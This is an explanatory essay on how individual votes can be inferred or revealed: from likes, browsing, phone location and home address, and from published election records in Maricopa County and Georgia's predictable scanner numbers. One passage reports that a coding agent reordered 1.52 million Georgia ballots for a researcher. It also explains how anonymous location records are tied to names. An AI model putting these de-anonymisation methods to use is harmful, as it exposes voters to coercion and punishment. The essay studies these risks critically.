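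Having several parties can also make votes harder to predict. A Green voter may read much the same sites as a Social Democrat, and the German model had to separate Green voters from everybody else. But the number of parties can't be the whole explanation, because Denmark has many too, and political likes there identified the right party out of nine for 61% of the people who had given any. Those people were a politically active minority, whereas the German study tested everyone who had agreed to the tracking, including people who rarely think about politics. Bach and colleagues mention a similar gap on Twitter, where earlier classifiers were right for more than 90% of very politically active users but only about 65% of ordinary ones.

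Browsing might reveal more in a country with two main parties and partisan news. Comarela, Durairajan and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Candidate Preference through Web Browsing History*, studied about 120,000 Americans during the eight weeks before the 2016 election, without knowing whom any of them supported. They first labelled everyone in a state as a supporter of the candidate who led its polls, and trained a model on those labels. They then relabelled the people in each state, marking those with the highest predicted probability of supporting Clinton as her supporters, so that her share matched the polls. They repeated the training and relabelling until the labels stopped changing.

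The predicted state results had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones. But the researchers had tuned the model to each state's polls in September, so some of that success came from the polls. Nobody could check the guesses about individuals. The model improved when the researchers added sites people had reached through links on Facebook and Twitter, but adding sites reached through search engines made no significant difference, which fits the contrast with likes.

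All three studies ignored most of what was on the pages. They recorded that someone had visited a newspaper's site, for example, but not whether she had read about abortion or football. Comarela and colleagues found in early tests that using longer web addresses generally didn't improve predictions, but a language model might extract more information from the text of the pages and search queries.

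### Home and neighborhood

A phone's location can reveal where its owner lives, whether she attended a political event and her daily movements. Researchers seem to have checked guesses about individuals' politics against those people's own answers only when the guesses were based on home address, and they took the addresses from voter files, not phones.

It is easy to work out where a phone's owner lives, because most people sleep at home. *The Effect of Partisanship and Political Advertising on Close Family Ties* (2017) used location data from more than 10 million American smartphones and inferred each owner's home from where the phone was between 1 and 4 a.m. over three weeks. The election result in the owner's home precinct then provides a first guess at their vote. If 70% of the precinct's voters voted Republican, a voter picked at random from it has a 70% chance of having done so.

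Many studies of location and politics rely only on how a person's home area voted. Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experienced partisan segregation across patterns of mobility behavior in US cities*, followed phones in 11 American metropolitan areas and scored each owner by how their home precinct had voted in 2016. *Offline interactions predict voting patterns better than online networks* (2025), which Tizzoni co-wrote, studied which Facebook users had been near one another and inferred each person's party from their home county. These methods can describe a city or a county but, like the weaker voter files, they don't distinguish between neighbors.

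Brown and Enos, in *Supplemental Information for The Measurement of Partisan Sorting for 180 Million Voters*, went further, combining the neighborhood with facts about the voter. They needed to estimate the party of Americans whose voter file didn't show one. The precinct's vote supplied the prior, after they had subtracted the neighbors whose party they already knew. They then updated it using the voter's race, age, gender and turnout in 2016. Leaving out independents, the calculation is

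$$P(R \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(x \mid R)\,P(R) + P(x \mid D)\,P(D)}$$

where $R$ and $D$ stand for Republican and Democrat, and $x$ is the voter's combination of traits. Suppose that the prior is 70% Republican, and that 2% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats have this combination of traits. The chance that the voter is a Republican is then 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.018), or 44%. The traits have outweighed the neighborhood, though only just.

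The method often leaves some doubt about a voter's party, because many of the probabilities it produced fell somewhere between 0 and 1. Brown and Enos checked their estimates against the party that 10,519 voters reported in a survey, though only 1.3% of the people invited by email responded. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (Brown, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and kept each estimate as a probability instead of assigning each voter a party. That works well for describing a voter's thousand nearest neighbors, but it can still leave an observer unsure about any one of them.

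A home address helps predict someone's vote because Americans tend to live near people who vote as they do. According to *Geographic Sorting and Affective Polarization*, more than half of American partisans live in neighborhoods where less than a third of the residents belong to the other party. But landlords and employers already know where their tenants and employees live, so they can make this guess without phone data. Phone data adds a record of where else people go.

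### Rallies and other political places

Nobody appears to have measured how accurately a phone's presence at a rally predicts its owner's vote, but it is probably strong evidence. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 phones stay at a party's rally for two hours. Of these, 8,500 belong to supporters who will vote for the party. The other 1,500 belong to police officers, reporters, vendors, opponents and onlookers, a third of whom will vote for it anyway. A guess that every owner votes for the party would be right 90% of the time. But most voters never go to a rally, so the observer would learn nothing about them. As with political likes, the evidence is best for people who have already shown their politics in public. Unlike likes, though, phone location can let an observer list people who would otherwise be anonymous in a crowd.

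Companies have used location data to profile people at political events. In June 2020, BuzzFeed News reported that the data company Mobilewalla had analysed 16,902 phones at protests over the killing of George Floyd in Atlanta, Los Angeles, Minneapolis and New York. The company estimated the protesters' age, gender and race. It published totals and did not try to predict votes, but it needed data on individual phones to produce those totals. The US Federal Trade Commission later took action against Mobilewalla and other location data brokers.

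Everyday places reveal much less than rallies. Tonin and colleagues scored places from −1, if all the visitors came from precincts that voted entirely Democratic, to +1, if they all came from precincts that voted entirely Republican. Parks scored 0.12 lower than the typical place in the same city, and golf courses 0.06 higher. These differences are small and based on how the visitors' neighbors voted, so belonging to a golf club is poor evidence of a person's own vote.

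### Patterns of movement

Daily routines might reveal something even if no single place does. In *Lifestyle polarization on a college campus*, Talaifar, Jordan and colleagues used phone sensors and short surveys during the day to look for differences in the everyday behavior of up to 1,229 students. All the students attended the same university, so the results don't simply reflect differences between cities and the countryside.

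Movement sensed by phones was only weakly related to political orientation. In Talaifar and colleagues' whole-day results, no measure of it had a correlation above 0.09. Liberals' phones spent slightly more time stationary and also more time in transit, while conservatives walked slightly more. If movement and political orientation both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.09 would let someone guess which side of the political median a person was on about 53% of the time. Correlations were slightly higher in the surveys, at 0.17 for time at fraternities and sororities and 0.13 for time at religious facilities, both of which conservatives visited more.

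A model that combined dozens of such measures would probably predict political orientation better than any one of them. But no study seems to have tested how accurately movement alone predicts an individual's orientation, let alone a vote. In a second study, Talaifar and colleagues asked members of the same community how liberals and conservatives behaved, and the respondents overestimated the differences. A boss who guesses an employee's politics from her habits may also be more confident than he should be.

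Where people go also reveals little that their home address doesn't. Tonin and colleagues calculated the political make-up of the places each person visited, again using visitors' home precincts. In most of the cities they studied, people's home county and census tract accounted for the great majority of the variation. In Miami, where people from the same tract differed most, those differences accounted for only 26% of the variation.

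### From a device number to a name

Companies often describe location records as anonymous because a code replaces each person's name. *Trading Privacy for the Greater Social Good* (2020) used such records, which a data company had gathered from hundreds of ordinary apps for news, weather, maps and fitness. Each row contained a user's code, the coordinates, the time, the speed of travel and the type of app that recorded them.

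The code doesn't protect the user much, because it stays the same from one row to the next. Anyone with the data can put all the rows for one code in order and follow a single phone for months. The researchers took the phone's most frequent location between 3 and 5 a.m. as the owner's home. To find a name, an observer could look up that address in a voter file or a property register. If several adults live there, the phone's location during working hours may show which of them owns it. The method works less well for people who work at night, and in apartment blocks, where the coordinates may not distinguish one flat from the next.

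An observer can also start with a person and search location records for that person's phone. *Unique in the Crowd*, a 2013 study by de Montjoye and colleagues, used 15 months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people. The records showed only the hour and the nearest antenna, but four random points from a person's record were enough to single out 95% of the people.

To name 95% of the people in the data, a stranger would first have to know where each of them had been on four occasions. An employer often knows this about an employee, because he has her home address and working hours and may remember a conference she attended in March and a client she visited in May. If only one phone in the data was in all those places, it is almost certainly hers, and the same record shows where she was on the evening of a rally.

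## Votes recovered from election records in Arizona and Georgia

The reasoning used to identify one phone among millions also works on ballots. If a man knows that his neighbor voted by mail, and every mail voter in her precinct chose the same candidate, he can work out her vote from the published results.

A person's ballot shows how she voted, even if her likes or browsing suggest otherwise. It also reveals her choices in contests that are very hard to predict. Knowing that someone is a Democrat, for example, doesn't help predict which of five Democrats she chose in a primary.

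A model can at least guess the vote of anyone who leaves a digital trace, but election records reveal a vote only when their details single someone out or the equipment is faulty. The risk in Maricopa County, Arizona, came from small groups of voters, while in Georgia it came from faulty scanners.

### When everyone in a group votes alike

Officials publish separate vote totals for each group of voters that Kuriwaki and colleagues call a reporting unit, such as a whole precinct or only the people who voted by mail there. If everyone in a unit votes the same way, the totals reveal how each of them voted. How often this happens depends on the unit's size and how lopsided the contest is.

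Suppose a unit has $N$ voters, and each of them supports candidate $h$ with probability $w_h$. The chance that all of them choose candidate $h$ is $w_h^N$. Adding this up over the $H$ candidates gives the chance of a unanimous result, which would reveal all $N$ votes. The expected number of voters whose choice the result reveals is therefore

$$E[R] = N \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h^{N}$$

With ten voters and two candidates who have 70% and 30% support, the average number of votes revealed is $10 \times (0.7^{10} + 0.3^{10})$, or about 0.28. About 3% of such groups vote unanimously, which reveals all ten votes, and the other 97% reveal none.

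| Voters in the unit | Expected number revealed, 70/30 contest | Expected number revealed, 95/5 contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 3.87 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 5.99 |
| 30 | 0.0007 | 6.44 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.59 |

A group of 30 voters protects its members almost completely in a 70/30 contest because it is very unlikely to be unanimous. In a 95/5 contest, it is unanimous about a fifth of the time, which reveals how every member voted. Secrecy therefore depends partly on how much the voters in a group disagree.

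The formula treats voters as independent. Small groups often include couples and families who tend to vote alike, so real groups are probably unanimous somewhat more often than it predicts. Skipped contests make unanimity less common, because a single blank breaks it. In Maricopa County, nearly 40% of voters left a typical question about keeping a judge in office blank, compared with 0.4% for president. Kuriwaki and colleagues therefore found that results revealed votes for president and other top offices more often than votes on judges, even though the top contests were closer.

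### Two million ballots in Maricopa County

After the 2020 election, Maricopa County became the best-known site of a national argument over whether the public should be able to see individual ballots. Skeptics of the result wanted to count the votes themselves. Some places, including Alaska, Maryland and Georgia, release cast vote records, electronic records that each show all the choices on one anonymous ballot. Officials in Indiana, Missouri and South Carolina have refused requests for them, partly because they feared that people could use them to identify voters.

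Kuriwaki and colleagues used the county's cast vote records to measure that risk. They rebuilt the November 2020 results at several levels of detail and counted the voters whose vote in at least one of the roughly 60 contests on the ballot would be revealed with certainty.

| Results published by | Voters with at least one vote revealed | Share of 2,089,563 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
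| Precinct and voting method | 1,088 | 0.05% |
| Individual ballot | 3,492 | 0.17% |

The county already publishes results by precinct and voting method, which reveal how a few people voted. Releasing every ballot would have roughly tripled the number of voters exposed this way, but it would still have revealed nothing about more than 99.8% of voters.

The number rises because a ballot record also shows the ballot style, the set of contests the voter could vote in, which divides voters into smaller groups. Seeing all of a person's choices together does not by itself help. Kuriwaki and colleagues give the example of ten in-person voters who all chose Trump, six of whom also voted for a tax measure while four left it blank. An observer who has all ten ballots knows how everyone voted for president, but can't tell who supported the tax. This holds only if the observer knows nothing else about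 the voters. If a friend has told him about an unusual write-in vote, he can look for the ballot that contains it and read the rest.

The risk fell mostly on voters who cast two uncommon kinds of ballot. At least one vote was revealed for 26.7% of people who cast provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they have checked that the voter is eligible, and for 22.7% of people who cast federal-only ballots. Arizona requires proof of citizenship to vote in state contests but cannot require it for federal ones, so voters who have not supplied proof get a ballot with only the federal contests. Together these two kinds of ballot made up 0.6% of the total and 86% of the ballots with a revealed vote. For everyone else, the risk was about one in 4,200. A county official could therefore truthfully say that publishing ballots is safe for nearly everyone, even if doing so exposed votes from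 about a quarter of the people who cast these two kinds of ballot. Redacting small groups or adding noise to the results would reduce the risk.

These figures count only votes revealed to the general public. A voter can sometimes use her own vote to work out how everyone else in her group voted. If 20 people in a precinct vote by mail and 19 choose Trump, the one Biden voter knows how each of the other 19 voted. Counting cases like this raises the figure for individual ballots from 3,492 to 6,290. If two people, such as a married couple, tell each other how they voted and compare that with the results, it rises to 8,900. Only particular neighbors can infer these additional votes, but in a small community a voter may care more about keeping her vote from those neighbors than from strangers.

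Kuriwaki and colleagues compared Maricopa with 160 other counties and found that it had far fewer voters in tiny precincts but more than twice as many in tiny groups at the level of individual ballots. They expect its precinct figure to be near the low end for American counties and its ballot figure near the high end. Primaries are riskier because fewer people vote in the same number of precincts. In Maricopa's 2022 primary, voters were two to five times as likely to have a vote revealed as in the 2020 general election.

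### What an election adds to a guess

An observer usually has some idea of how a person votes before seeing any results. Several formal definitions of privacy therefore count only the change from the observer's belief before the results (the prior) to the belief after them (the posterior) as a loss of privacy. Without such a rule, everyone in a town that votes 97% for one party would seem to have lost their privacy even before the election, because an observer could already guess their votes with high confidence.

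Suppose an observer gives one woman a 95% chance of voting for A, based on her likes and her address, and gives another a 50% chance. Each is in a small group that votes unanimously for A, so the observer then knows both votes with certainty. By the formal measure, however, the loss of privacy from the election is 5 percentage points for the first woman and 50 for the second.

This is a sensible way to judge election officials, who control what they publish but not what people like on Facebook. It doesn't work well for judging whether a voter is safe, because an employer who wants to punish supporters of A will act on the posterior whatever its source. The first woman was nearly exposed before any ballots were counted, so changing how officials report results could not have helped her much.

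Many of the votes that Maricopa's results would reveal could often have been guessed from the voter's address. Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the revealed votes for president with those of people living nearby, and revealed Biden and Trump voters mostly agreed with the local majority. In the only precinct that was unanimous for president, about three-quarters of all voters within ten miles had made the same choice. The exceptions were 31 supporters of the Libertarian candidate who had at least one vote revealed. Libertarians were about 2% of the county's voters and did not cluster in particular neighborhoods, so an observer with only an address would almost never have guessed such a vote.

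Published results can also strengthen a guess when the group is divided. Imagine a reporting unit with two voters, one of whom voted for A and the other for B. An observer who knows nothing about them has to treat each as equally likely to be A's supporter. Now suppose that their digital traces give the first voter a 90% chance of choosing A and the second a 10% chance. The result could have come about in two ways. Either both voted as expected, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or both voted against expectations, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1. The posterior probability that the first voter chose A is

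$$P(\text{first chose A} \mid \text{one vote each}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.99$$

The observer would be wrong about the first voter one time in ten if he used traces alone. Knowing the result as well would reduce this to about one time in 82, because it rules out the cases in which he was wrong about only one of the two voters.

The result would not help the observer if the two voters seemed equally likely to choose A. If both had a 90% chance, he would learn from a tie that one of them had voted for B but not which one, and his estimate for each would fall from 90% to 50%. The benefit also shrinks quickly in larger groups. With five voters at 90%, five at 10% and a tied result, the estimate for each likely A supporter rises to about 95%. With fifty of each, it is barely above 90%.

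The count of 3,492 is therefore a minimum for an observer who also has traces. Kuriwaki and colleagues also counted voters whose choice the results would reveal with at least 95% probability, and found 3,829 for individual ballots. But they assumed that everyone in a group was equally likely to have cast each of its ballots, which an observer with traces would not assume. Nobody seems to have measured how many more votes such an observer could work out from real results. The number is probably limited, since fewer than 0.4% of Maricopa's voters were in groups of under ten even at the most detailed level.

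### Putting Georgia's ballots back in order

Kuriwaki and colleagues treated the ballots in each group as if they were in random order. They left out details such as time stamps, which could split a group further, arguing that officials can address those separately. Georgia did not do so in time for its primary on May 19, 2026.

Georgians who vote in person make their choices on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot. They then feed the ballot into a scanner, which saves an electronic record of it under a number that should look random. In October 2022, a team that included J. Alex Halderman, a voting technology specialist at the University of Michigan, disclosed that the numbers on one manufacturer's scanners were predictable. Anyone with the records could put them in the order the ballots were cast. The flaw doesn't allow anyone to change a vote, and the order doesn't identify voters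 by itself. But someone who also knows who voted hundredth on a scanner, for example, can find that person's ballot record.

Max Springer, a researcher at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reported in the center's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026) that a coding agent had recovered the casting order of 1.52 million ballots from Georgia's May primary within a few hours. Springer, who is not a security researcher and had never been to Georgia, paid $20 for access to the agent, a language model that writes programs, runs them and corrects them until they work. He gave it the published research on the flaw and two kinds of public file from the primary. The method worked in 114 of the 139 counties he examined and covered 98.9% of the in-person ballots there. The agent never refused or raised concerns.

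The 1.52 million figure is the number of ballots Springer could put in order, not the number of people whose votes he learned. From the two public files, he could match about 1% of early in-person voters to a specific ballot. Each of these people was the only one of their party and ballot type to vote in their precinct on a particular day, so only one ballot could be theirs. They are the equivalent of Maricopa's groups of one. The 1% apparently leaves out larger groups whose members all made the same choice, so probably more people had at least one vote revealed.

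Springer got much further in two places where he obtained additional public records from the polls. In Heard County, one of the smallest in the state, 650 people had voted early in person. The agent matched most of them to a specific ballot and narrowed down the rest "to within a single swap", meaning that two voters and two ballots could be paired either way. It did about as well with the 1,860 early voters at Ball Ground, a busy voting site in Cherokee County. Springer believes he could repeat this in any affected county, which is plausible because the scanners share the flaw. However, the two places he tested had only about 2,500 early voters together, a tiny fraction of the 1.52 million.

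An observer who can't tell which of two voters cast which of two ballots may still learn how they voted. If both ballots include a vote for the same candidate, it doesn't matter who cast which. In a contest with 70/30 support, two independent voters agree 58% of the time. If the votes differ, the observer might be able to use the voters' digital traces to match each vote to a voter. Evidence of party wouldn't help, because people who took different parties' ballots are already easy to tell apart, so any unresolved pair must have taken the same party's ballot. The observer would need evidence of which primary candidate each voter preferred, such as a like on that candidate's page.

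Nobody can check most of these matches, for the same reason that nobody can check most inferred votes, but one voter has confirmed a match. In *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures* (Glover, 2026), a law student at the University of Georgia describes agreeing in writing to let a stranger look for his May ballot. Three days before the November election, the stranger, using only public information, correctly named every candidate the student had chosen. One success is not enough to estimate an error rate, but getting a whole ballot right by luck is very unlikely.

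Public records already show which party's ballot each primary voter took, which is a strong clue to how they will vote in November, so recovering the ballot itself adds less to that prediction than it otherwise would. The ballot does reveal which of the party's candidates the voter preferred, and a county employee whose boss is running for sheriff might have good reason to hide that. General elections should produce fewer matches from the two public files alone, because officials no longer divide voters by party and fewer people would be alone in their group. More detailed records of when people voted would be just as revealing as in a primary.

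Online voting can also reveal how people vote, even when the connection is encrypted. Encryption hides a message's content but not necessarily its length, so someone monitoring a voter's connection may be able to tell whether the page confirming the vote contains a long candidate name or a short one.

### From the 2022 disclosure to the 2026 election

The scanners' manufacturer, then called Dominion and now Liberty Vote, recommended a software update that reportedly fixes the flaw. Many other jurisdictions installed it, and some states never released the records an attacker would need. Georgia is the only state that uses the system statewide, and its open records law gave the public access to key documents. An expert at the nonpartisan group Verified Voting told Brumback the combination was a "perfect storm".

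The office of Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, said it had not installed the update because the office had not certified it, installation would take months, and the legislature had not provided the money. Its spokesman showed the Guardian emails and phone records of requests for funds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Georgia Holds Emergency Election Meeting After a Researcher Used AI* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report. Legislators were meanwhile arguing about whether to replace the whole voting system. In June 2026 they postponed that decision until 2028 (Groves, *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028*, 2026).

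Georgia restricted access to the records instead. In July and August, Raffensperger's office told counties to send it any requests for certain records. It would release those records only after blacking out the numbers that reveal their order, and it would withhold some other documents. The office was also working with a vendor to scramble the order of the records before publishing them.

Experts disagreed about how much of this was necessary. Ben Adida, who founded the election technology nonprofit VotingWorks, told the state election board that redacting the numbers would "substantially address" the flaw. Halderman said that the state would also need to scramble the records. Marilyn Marks, who runs the election transparency group Coalition for Good Governance, objected that both measures leave traceable originals with officials and their contractors. Her objection is serious, because the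 secret ballot was supposed to protect voters from officials, among others. Redaction would still help, since an outsider like Springer would no longer get what he needed.

Gabriel Sterling, a senior official in Raffensperger's office, doubted that anyone had much reason to exploit the flaw. He told Brumback that someone who wanted to buy or coerce votes would find it easier to use mail ballots, and that a campaign could more cheaply contact additional voters who fit a certain profile. The point about cost is probably true for a campaign, which can tolerate being wrong about many of the people it contacts, but it is less convincing for an employer or a husband who wants to know how one particular person voted. When Sterling made this argument, Springer had already recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots for $20.

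The state election board had been arguing about the flaw since the summer. In August it rejected board member Salleigh Grubbs's proposal to require the software update by mid-September. Some members doubted that they had the authority to order the secretary of state to do this, and worried about making the change so close to an election. On September 28 the board voted 3–2 to let its executive director, James Mills, seek help from the federal government. Mills then wrote to the Justice and Homeland Security departments, asking them to order major changes to the voting equipment. *Georgia election board director allegedly goes rogue, asks feds to crack down* (Huseman, 2026) reported that the board's chair said its members had neither seen nor approved the letters.

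On October 1, less than two weeks before early voting began, the board held an emergency meeting to consider a proposal from the Georgia Republican Party and the Republican National Committee. Poll workers would collect the paper ballots and shuffle them before scanning, so that recovering the scan order would not help anyone link ballots to voters. The idea is sound in principle, but it would have changed the routine at every polling place at very short notice. The board did not go ahead with it. According to *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan* (Thanawala, 2026), two Republican board members criticised their party's proposal. One of them, Janelle King, pointed out that counties would have to retrain their workers, and asked what would happen if a ballot fell out during the shuffling.

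Georgia voted on November 3 without the software update. The secretary of state's office said it had sent counties new instructions to deal with the flaw, but Glover wrote afterwards that he did not know whether they had worked. Ten days after the election, Marks and two Georgia voters sued VotingWorks, which receives cast vote records from the counties to help audit the count. The plaintiffs acknowledge that VotingWorks says it removes an identifying number before the files reach its server, but they argue that the remaining information often still allows someone to trace the ballots (Coalition for Good Governance, *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records*, 2026). The disagreement between Adida and Halderman about whether redaction is enough is now partly before a court. Later in November, another judge ordered Fulton County to give the state board its unredacted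 2020 election records, and the county appealed, citing ballot secrecy (Groves, *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board*, 2026).

None of these accounts describes anyone using the flaw to punish or pay a voter. Sara Tindall Ghazal, a member of the board, told Brumback that revealing how someone voted is a felony in Georgia, which she thought should deter people. But as the Coalition for Good Governance points out, an employer or a sheriff could act on the information without telling anyone. The restrictions on records also came too late to recall every copy. The stranger found Glover's ballot at the end of October, about three months after the state began telling counties to withhold such records.

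## The argument that inferred votes expose people to punishment

An employer who wants to punish political opponents can act on a prediction of how they voted, without leaked ballot records. Mainz and colleagues argue that, for a significant share of voters, such predictions have already undone much of the protection that the secret ballot used to give. They limit the argument to what happens after an election, and concede that a prediction can't verify that a bought vote was cast as agreed. They are concerned with social ostracism, in which neighbors, relatives or co-workers shun someone over a vote, and social punishment, in which an employer fires the voter or a landlord evicts them.

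### Mary at St. John's Apartments

Mary, the voter in the referendum example, rents a flat in St. John's Apartments, a private complex whose landlord wants tenants who share his Catholic faith. It has a chapel, a priest visits several times a week, and the tenants drive one another to Mass on Sundays. The landlord begins to doubt the tenants' devotion and hires a data company to find out how each of them voted on same-sex marriage. The company buys the voter file to see who voted, scrapes social media profiles, and buys more data from firms whose terms the tenants have accepted. Mary has hidden her politics from her neighbors but has expressed progressive views on online political forums. The company reports a 92% chance that she voted in favor of same-sex marriage. The other tenants who voted very probably voted against it.

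In one version, the landlord shows the neighbors this result and the data behind it. They stop talking to Mary, inviting her to things and driving her to Mass, and after three months she moves out. She did vote for same-sex marriage, but the neighbors never learn this, because they don't need more certainty than 92%. In the other version, the landlord keeps the report to himself. He worries that Mary could sue if he evicted her over her vote, so he finds a trivial breach of the lease, such as a late payment or the wrong balcony furniture, and she is again gone within three months.

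The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. An observer with enough data can infer many people's votes with high accuracy.
2. People treat a high probability as if it were knowledge.
3. An inferred vote therefore has the same practical consequences for the voter as a revealed one.
4. So the secret ballot no longer protects these voters from ostracism and punishment.

### How accurate the inference would have to be

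Mainz and colleagues write of accuracy "approaching 100%" for past votes, but none of the evidence they cite shows accuracy near that level for voters in general. They cite the Danish study of likes, the 82.5% figure for 2016, Kosinski's work on faces and The Economist's 97% profile.

The rest of their argument is extrapolation: they ask how accurate a company would be with tens of thousands of facts if a dozen can produce 97%. They concede in a footnote that new data add less and less as they overlap with the old. The 97% profile illustrates this. An earlier paper by Uhrenfeldt and Mainz, included in Uhrenfeldt's *An Open Democracy* (2020), describes the same voter as a man instead of a woman, and the tool gave 97% both times. The German browsing records are another example, since they predicted party choice little better than demographics did.

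Still, the argument only has to hold for some voters, and Mainz and colleagues never say how large a "significant subset" is. For people who have repeatedly endorsed one party online, 90% is realistic. Mary, who has argued about politics on public forums, may well be one of them.

Her 92% could be badly wrong for another reason, which is that she lives at St. John's. Suppose the company built its model on a population that was evenly split over same-sex marriage. A probability of 92% then means that data like Mary's are 11.5 times as common among supporters as among opponents. But the landlord picked his tenants for their faith. If only one in ten of them supports same-sex marriage, and the data are just as telling inside the building as outside it, the correct probability is

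$$\frac{11.5 \times 0.1}{11.5 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.56$$

Unless the model already accounts for who lives in the building, the landlord's guess is close to a coin toss. Anyone looking for dissenters in a like-minded group faces this problem, and dissenters most need a secret ballot in such groups.

### Whether people treat a probability as knowledge

Mainz and colleagues support this step mainly with the story and with research showing that people reason badly about probabilities. Experiments on what people count as knowledge have had more mixed results. In *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, Friedman and Turri had 138 Americans each read one of three short stories. In one, a woman correctly says that a stranger's lottery ticket is a loser. Only 11% of readers said that she knew this, although the probability that she was right was far higher than 92%. In the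 other two, she correctly says that a striped animal is a zebra and not a painted mule. Of those who read that she was at a zoo, 78% said she knew, as did 73% of those who read that she was driving past a farm.

A second experiment varied only the evidence. In the story, a woman wonders whether a dancing bear is real or a person in a costume, and correctly decides that it is real. When she decided by looking again, 74% of readers said she knew the bear was real, compared with 42% when she decided by considering the odds.

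So people often don't regard a bare number, even a very high one, as knowledge. But they are more willing to accept probabilistic evidence when it concerns the particular case. Turri, in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, calls such evidence "inside" information, as opposed to "outside" information about a whole population. A report that 92% of women with Mary's age, job and car support same-sex marriage would be outside information. Her own forum posts, which the landlord shows to the neighbors, are inside information, so the neighbors would probably treat her vote as known.

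Whether people count something as knowledge also affects what they think it justifies. In *Knowledge Central*, Turri, Friedman and Keefner described a woman at a beach that officials had wrongly declared unsafe. Readers rated whether she should do things such as swim, encourage others to swim or take down the warning sign. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.0 if she "thinks" the water is safe, 3.7 if she "is certain" and 4.5 if she "knows". In a further experiment, ratings were higher for knowledge than for certainty only when the greater danger lay in acting and being wrong, rather than in failing to act.

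These readers were judging what a stranger ought to do. The landlord is deciding what suits him, and if he is wrong, most of the cost falls on Mary. Let $L$ be how much he minds keeping a tenant who voted for same-sex marriage, $C$ how much he minds losing one who voted against it, and $p$ the probability that Mary voted for it. Evicting her suits him if $pL > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

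If other applicants are waiting and $C$ is only a quarter of $L$, he will evict whenever the probability is above 20%. So he would evict Mary at either 56% or 92%, without believing that he knows how she voted. The argument therefore doesn't depend on people mistaking probability for knowledge, at least where one person can act alone and in private. Neighbors who have to justify their coldness to one another probably want something closer to proof.

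### Deniability and people wrongly labeled

Mary can deny the prediction, which she could not do if someone had read her vote off a marked ballot. In the earlier paper, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt call this plausible deniability and argue that it doesn't protect the secret ballot. They imagine a video camera in every voting booth that shows the voter's real choice 70% of the time and a fake recording 30% of the time. Every voter can claim that her recording is fake, yet the cameras clearly threaten the secret ballot.

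The example of a camera in a voting booth whose recordings are mostly fake shows that deniability is not enough for secrecy. But that camera would breach the voting process itself, unlike a model that infers votes from digital traces.

How much deniability helps depends on whether the voter gets a chance to deny the vote and whether she is believed. A mother who hears about the 92% may accept her daughter's denial because she wants to believe it. The neighbors have seen Mary's posts and would think a denial was a lie. The landlord who evicts her cites her balcony furniture and never mentions the vote, so she has no chance to deny it.

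Someone the model labels wrongly is in a worse position than Mary. Even if the 92% is properly calibrated, eight of every hundred people who receive that score voted the other way. Suppose one of them is Anna, another tenant, who takes the liberal side on most questions online but voted against same-sex marriage. The landlord evicts her for a vote she never cast. Under open voting she could have pointed to the public record, but a secret ballot gives her no receipt, because a coercer could demand to see it. The claim that an inferred vote has the same consequences as a revealed one is therefore false for Anna, since revealing her vote would have saved her home. A less accurate model would put more people in her position, as long as landlords still trusted it.

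Courts are wary of this kind of mistake. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* argues that a court relying on such statistics makes defendants wrongfully insecure, because the statistics leave open a possibility of innocence that the state must not ignore. But a landlord can use a pretext to punish Anna without a trial, and she may never find out that she was accused.

### Punished for a vote or for an opinion

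Suppose that Mary had instead voted against same-sex marriage, out of loyalty to her neighbors, and nothing else had changed. The company would still have reported 92%, and the neighbors would still have shunned her. Under open voting, changing her vote would have spared her. Mary is shunned for the opinion that her data reveal, which she had already posted on a forum. The secret ballot never hid opinions like that. In colonial Victoria, a tenant who made speeches against his landlord's candidate could have lost his lease even though his vote was secret.

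Mainz and colleagues could reply that a company can also use traces that express no opinion, such as the car Mary drives. If the landlord evicted her because of a guess based on her sedan, she would have disclosed nothing, and the complaint that technology had exposed her vote would be much stronger. This is right in principle, but the traces that allow a confident guess are mostly the ones in which people state or endorse something political. Evidence strong enough to make the neighbors sure of Mary's vote would therefore usually let them punish her for the views she expressed, however she voted.

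The story does describe a real loss. Mary was used to speaking freely to strangers online while staying quiet at home, and the company brought the two audiences together. She could protect herself by no longer posting, but she would then lose some of her freedom of speech. A tenant who agrees with the landlord in public, online and off, but votes against him is the kind of person the voting compartment was built to protect, and he is still fairly safe.

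### Political discrimination and screening

Employers sometimes penalize applicants for their politics. For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Gift and Gift (2015) sent 1,200 résumés to employers in two American counties, one very liberal and one very conservative. Applicants whose résumés linked them to the locally unpopular party got fewer replies than applicants who mentioned no party. Supporters of the popular party gained no significant advantage. Like the penalized applicants, Mary differs politically from most people around her.

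The evidence on housing is less direct. In *Political Considerations in Nonpolitical Decisions*, Shafranek asked university students to choose between invented roommates and found that they tended to avoid supporters of the other party. Living with someone is more intimate than renting them a flat, so landlords may care less about a tenant's politics. Mainz and colleagues point out that American landlords commonly use software to check applicants' credit, criminal records and past evictions. They can easily imagine a company adding politics to these checks, though they don't name one that has.

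In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas and other terrorist groups. The government revoked the visas of some students who had taken part in pro-Palestinian activism, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that targeting noncitizens for such speech violated the First Amendment. In April 2025, Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's team was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team.

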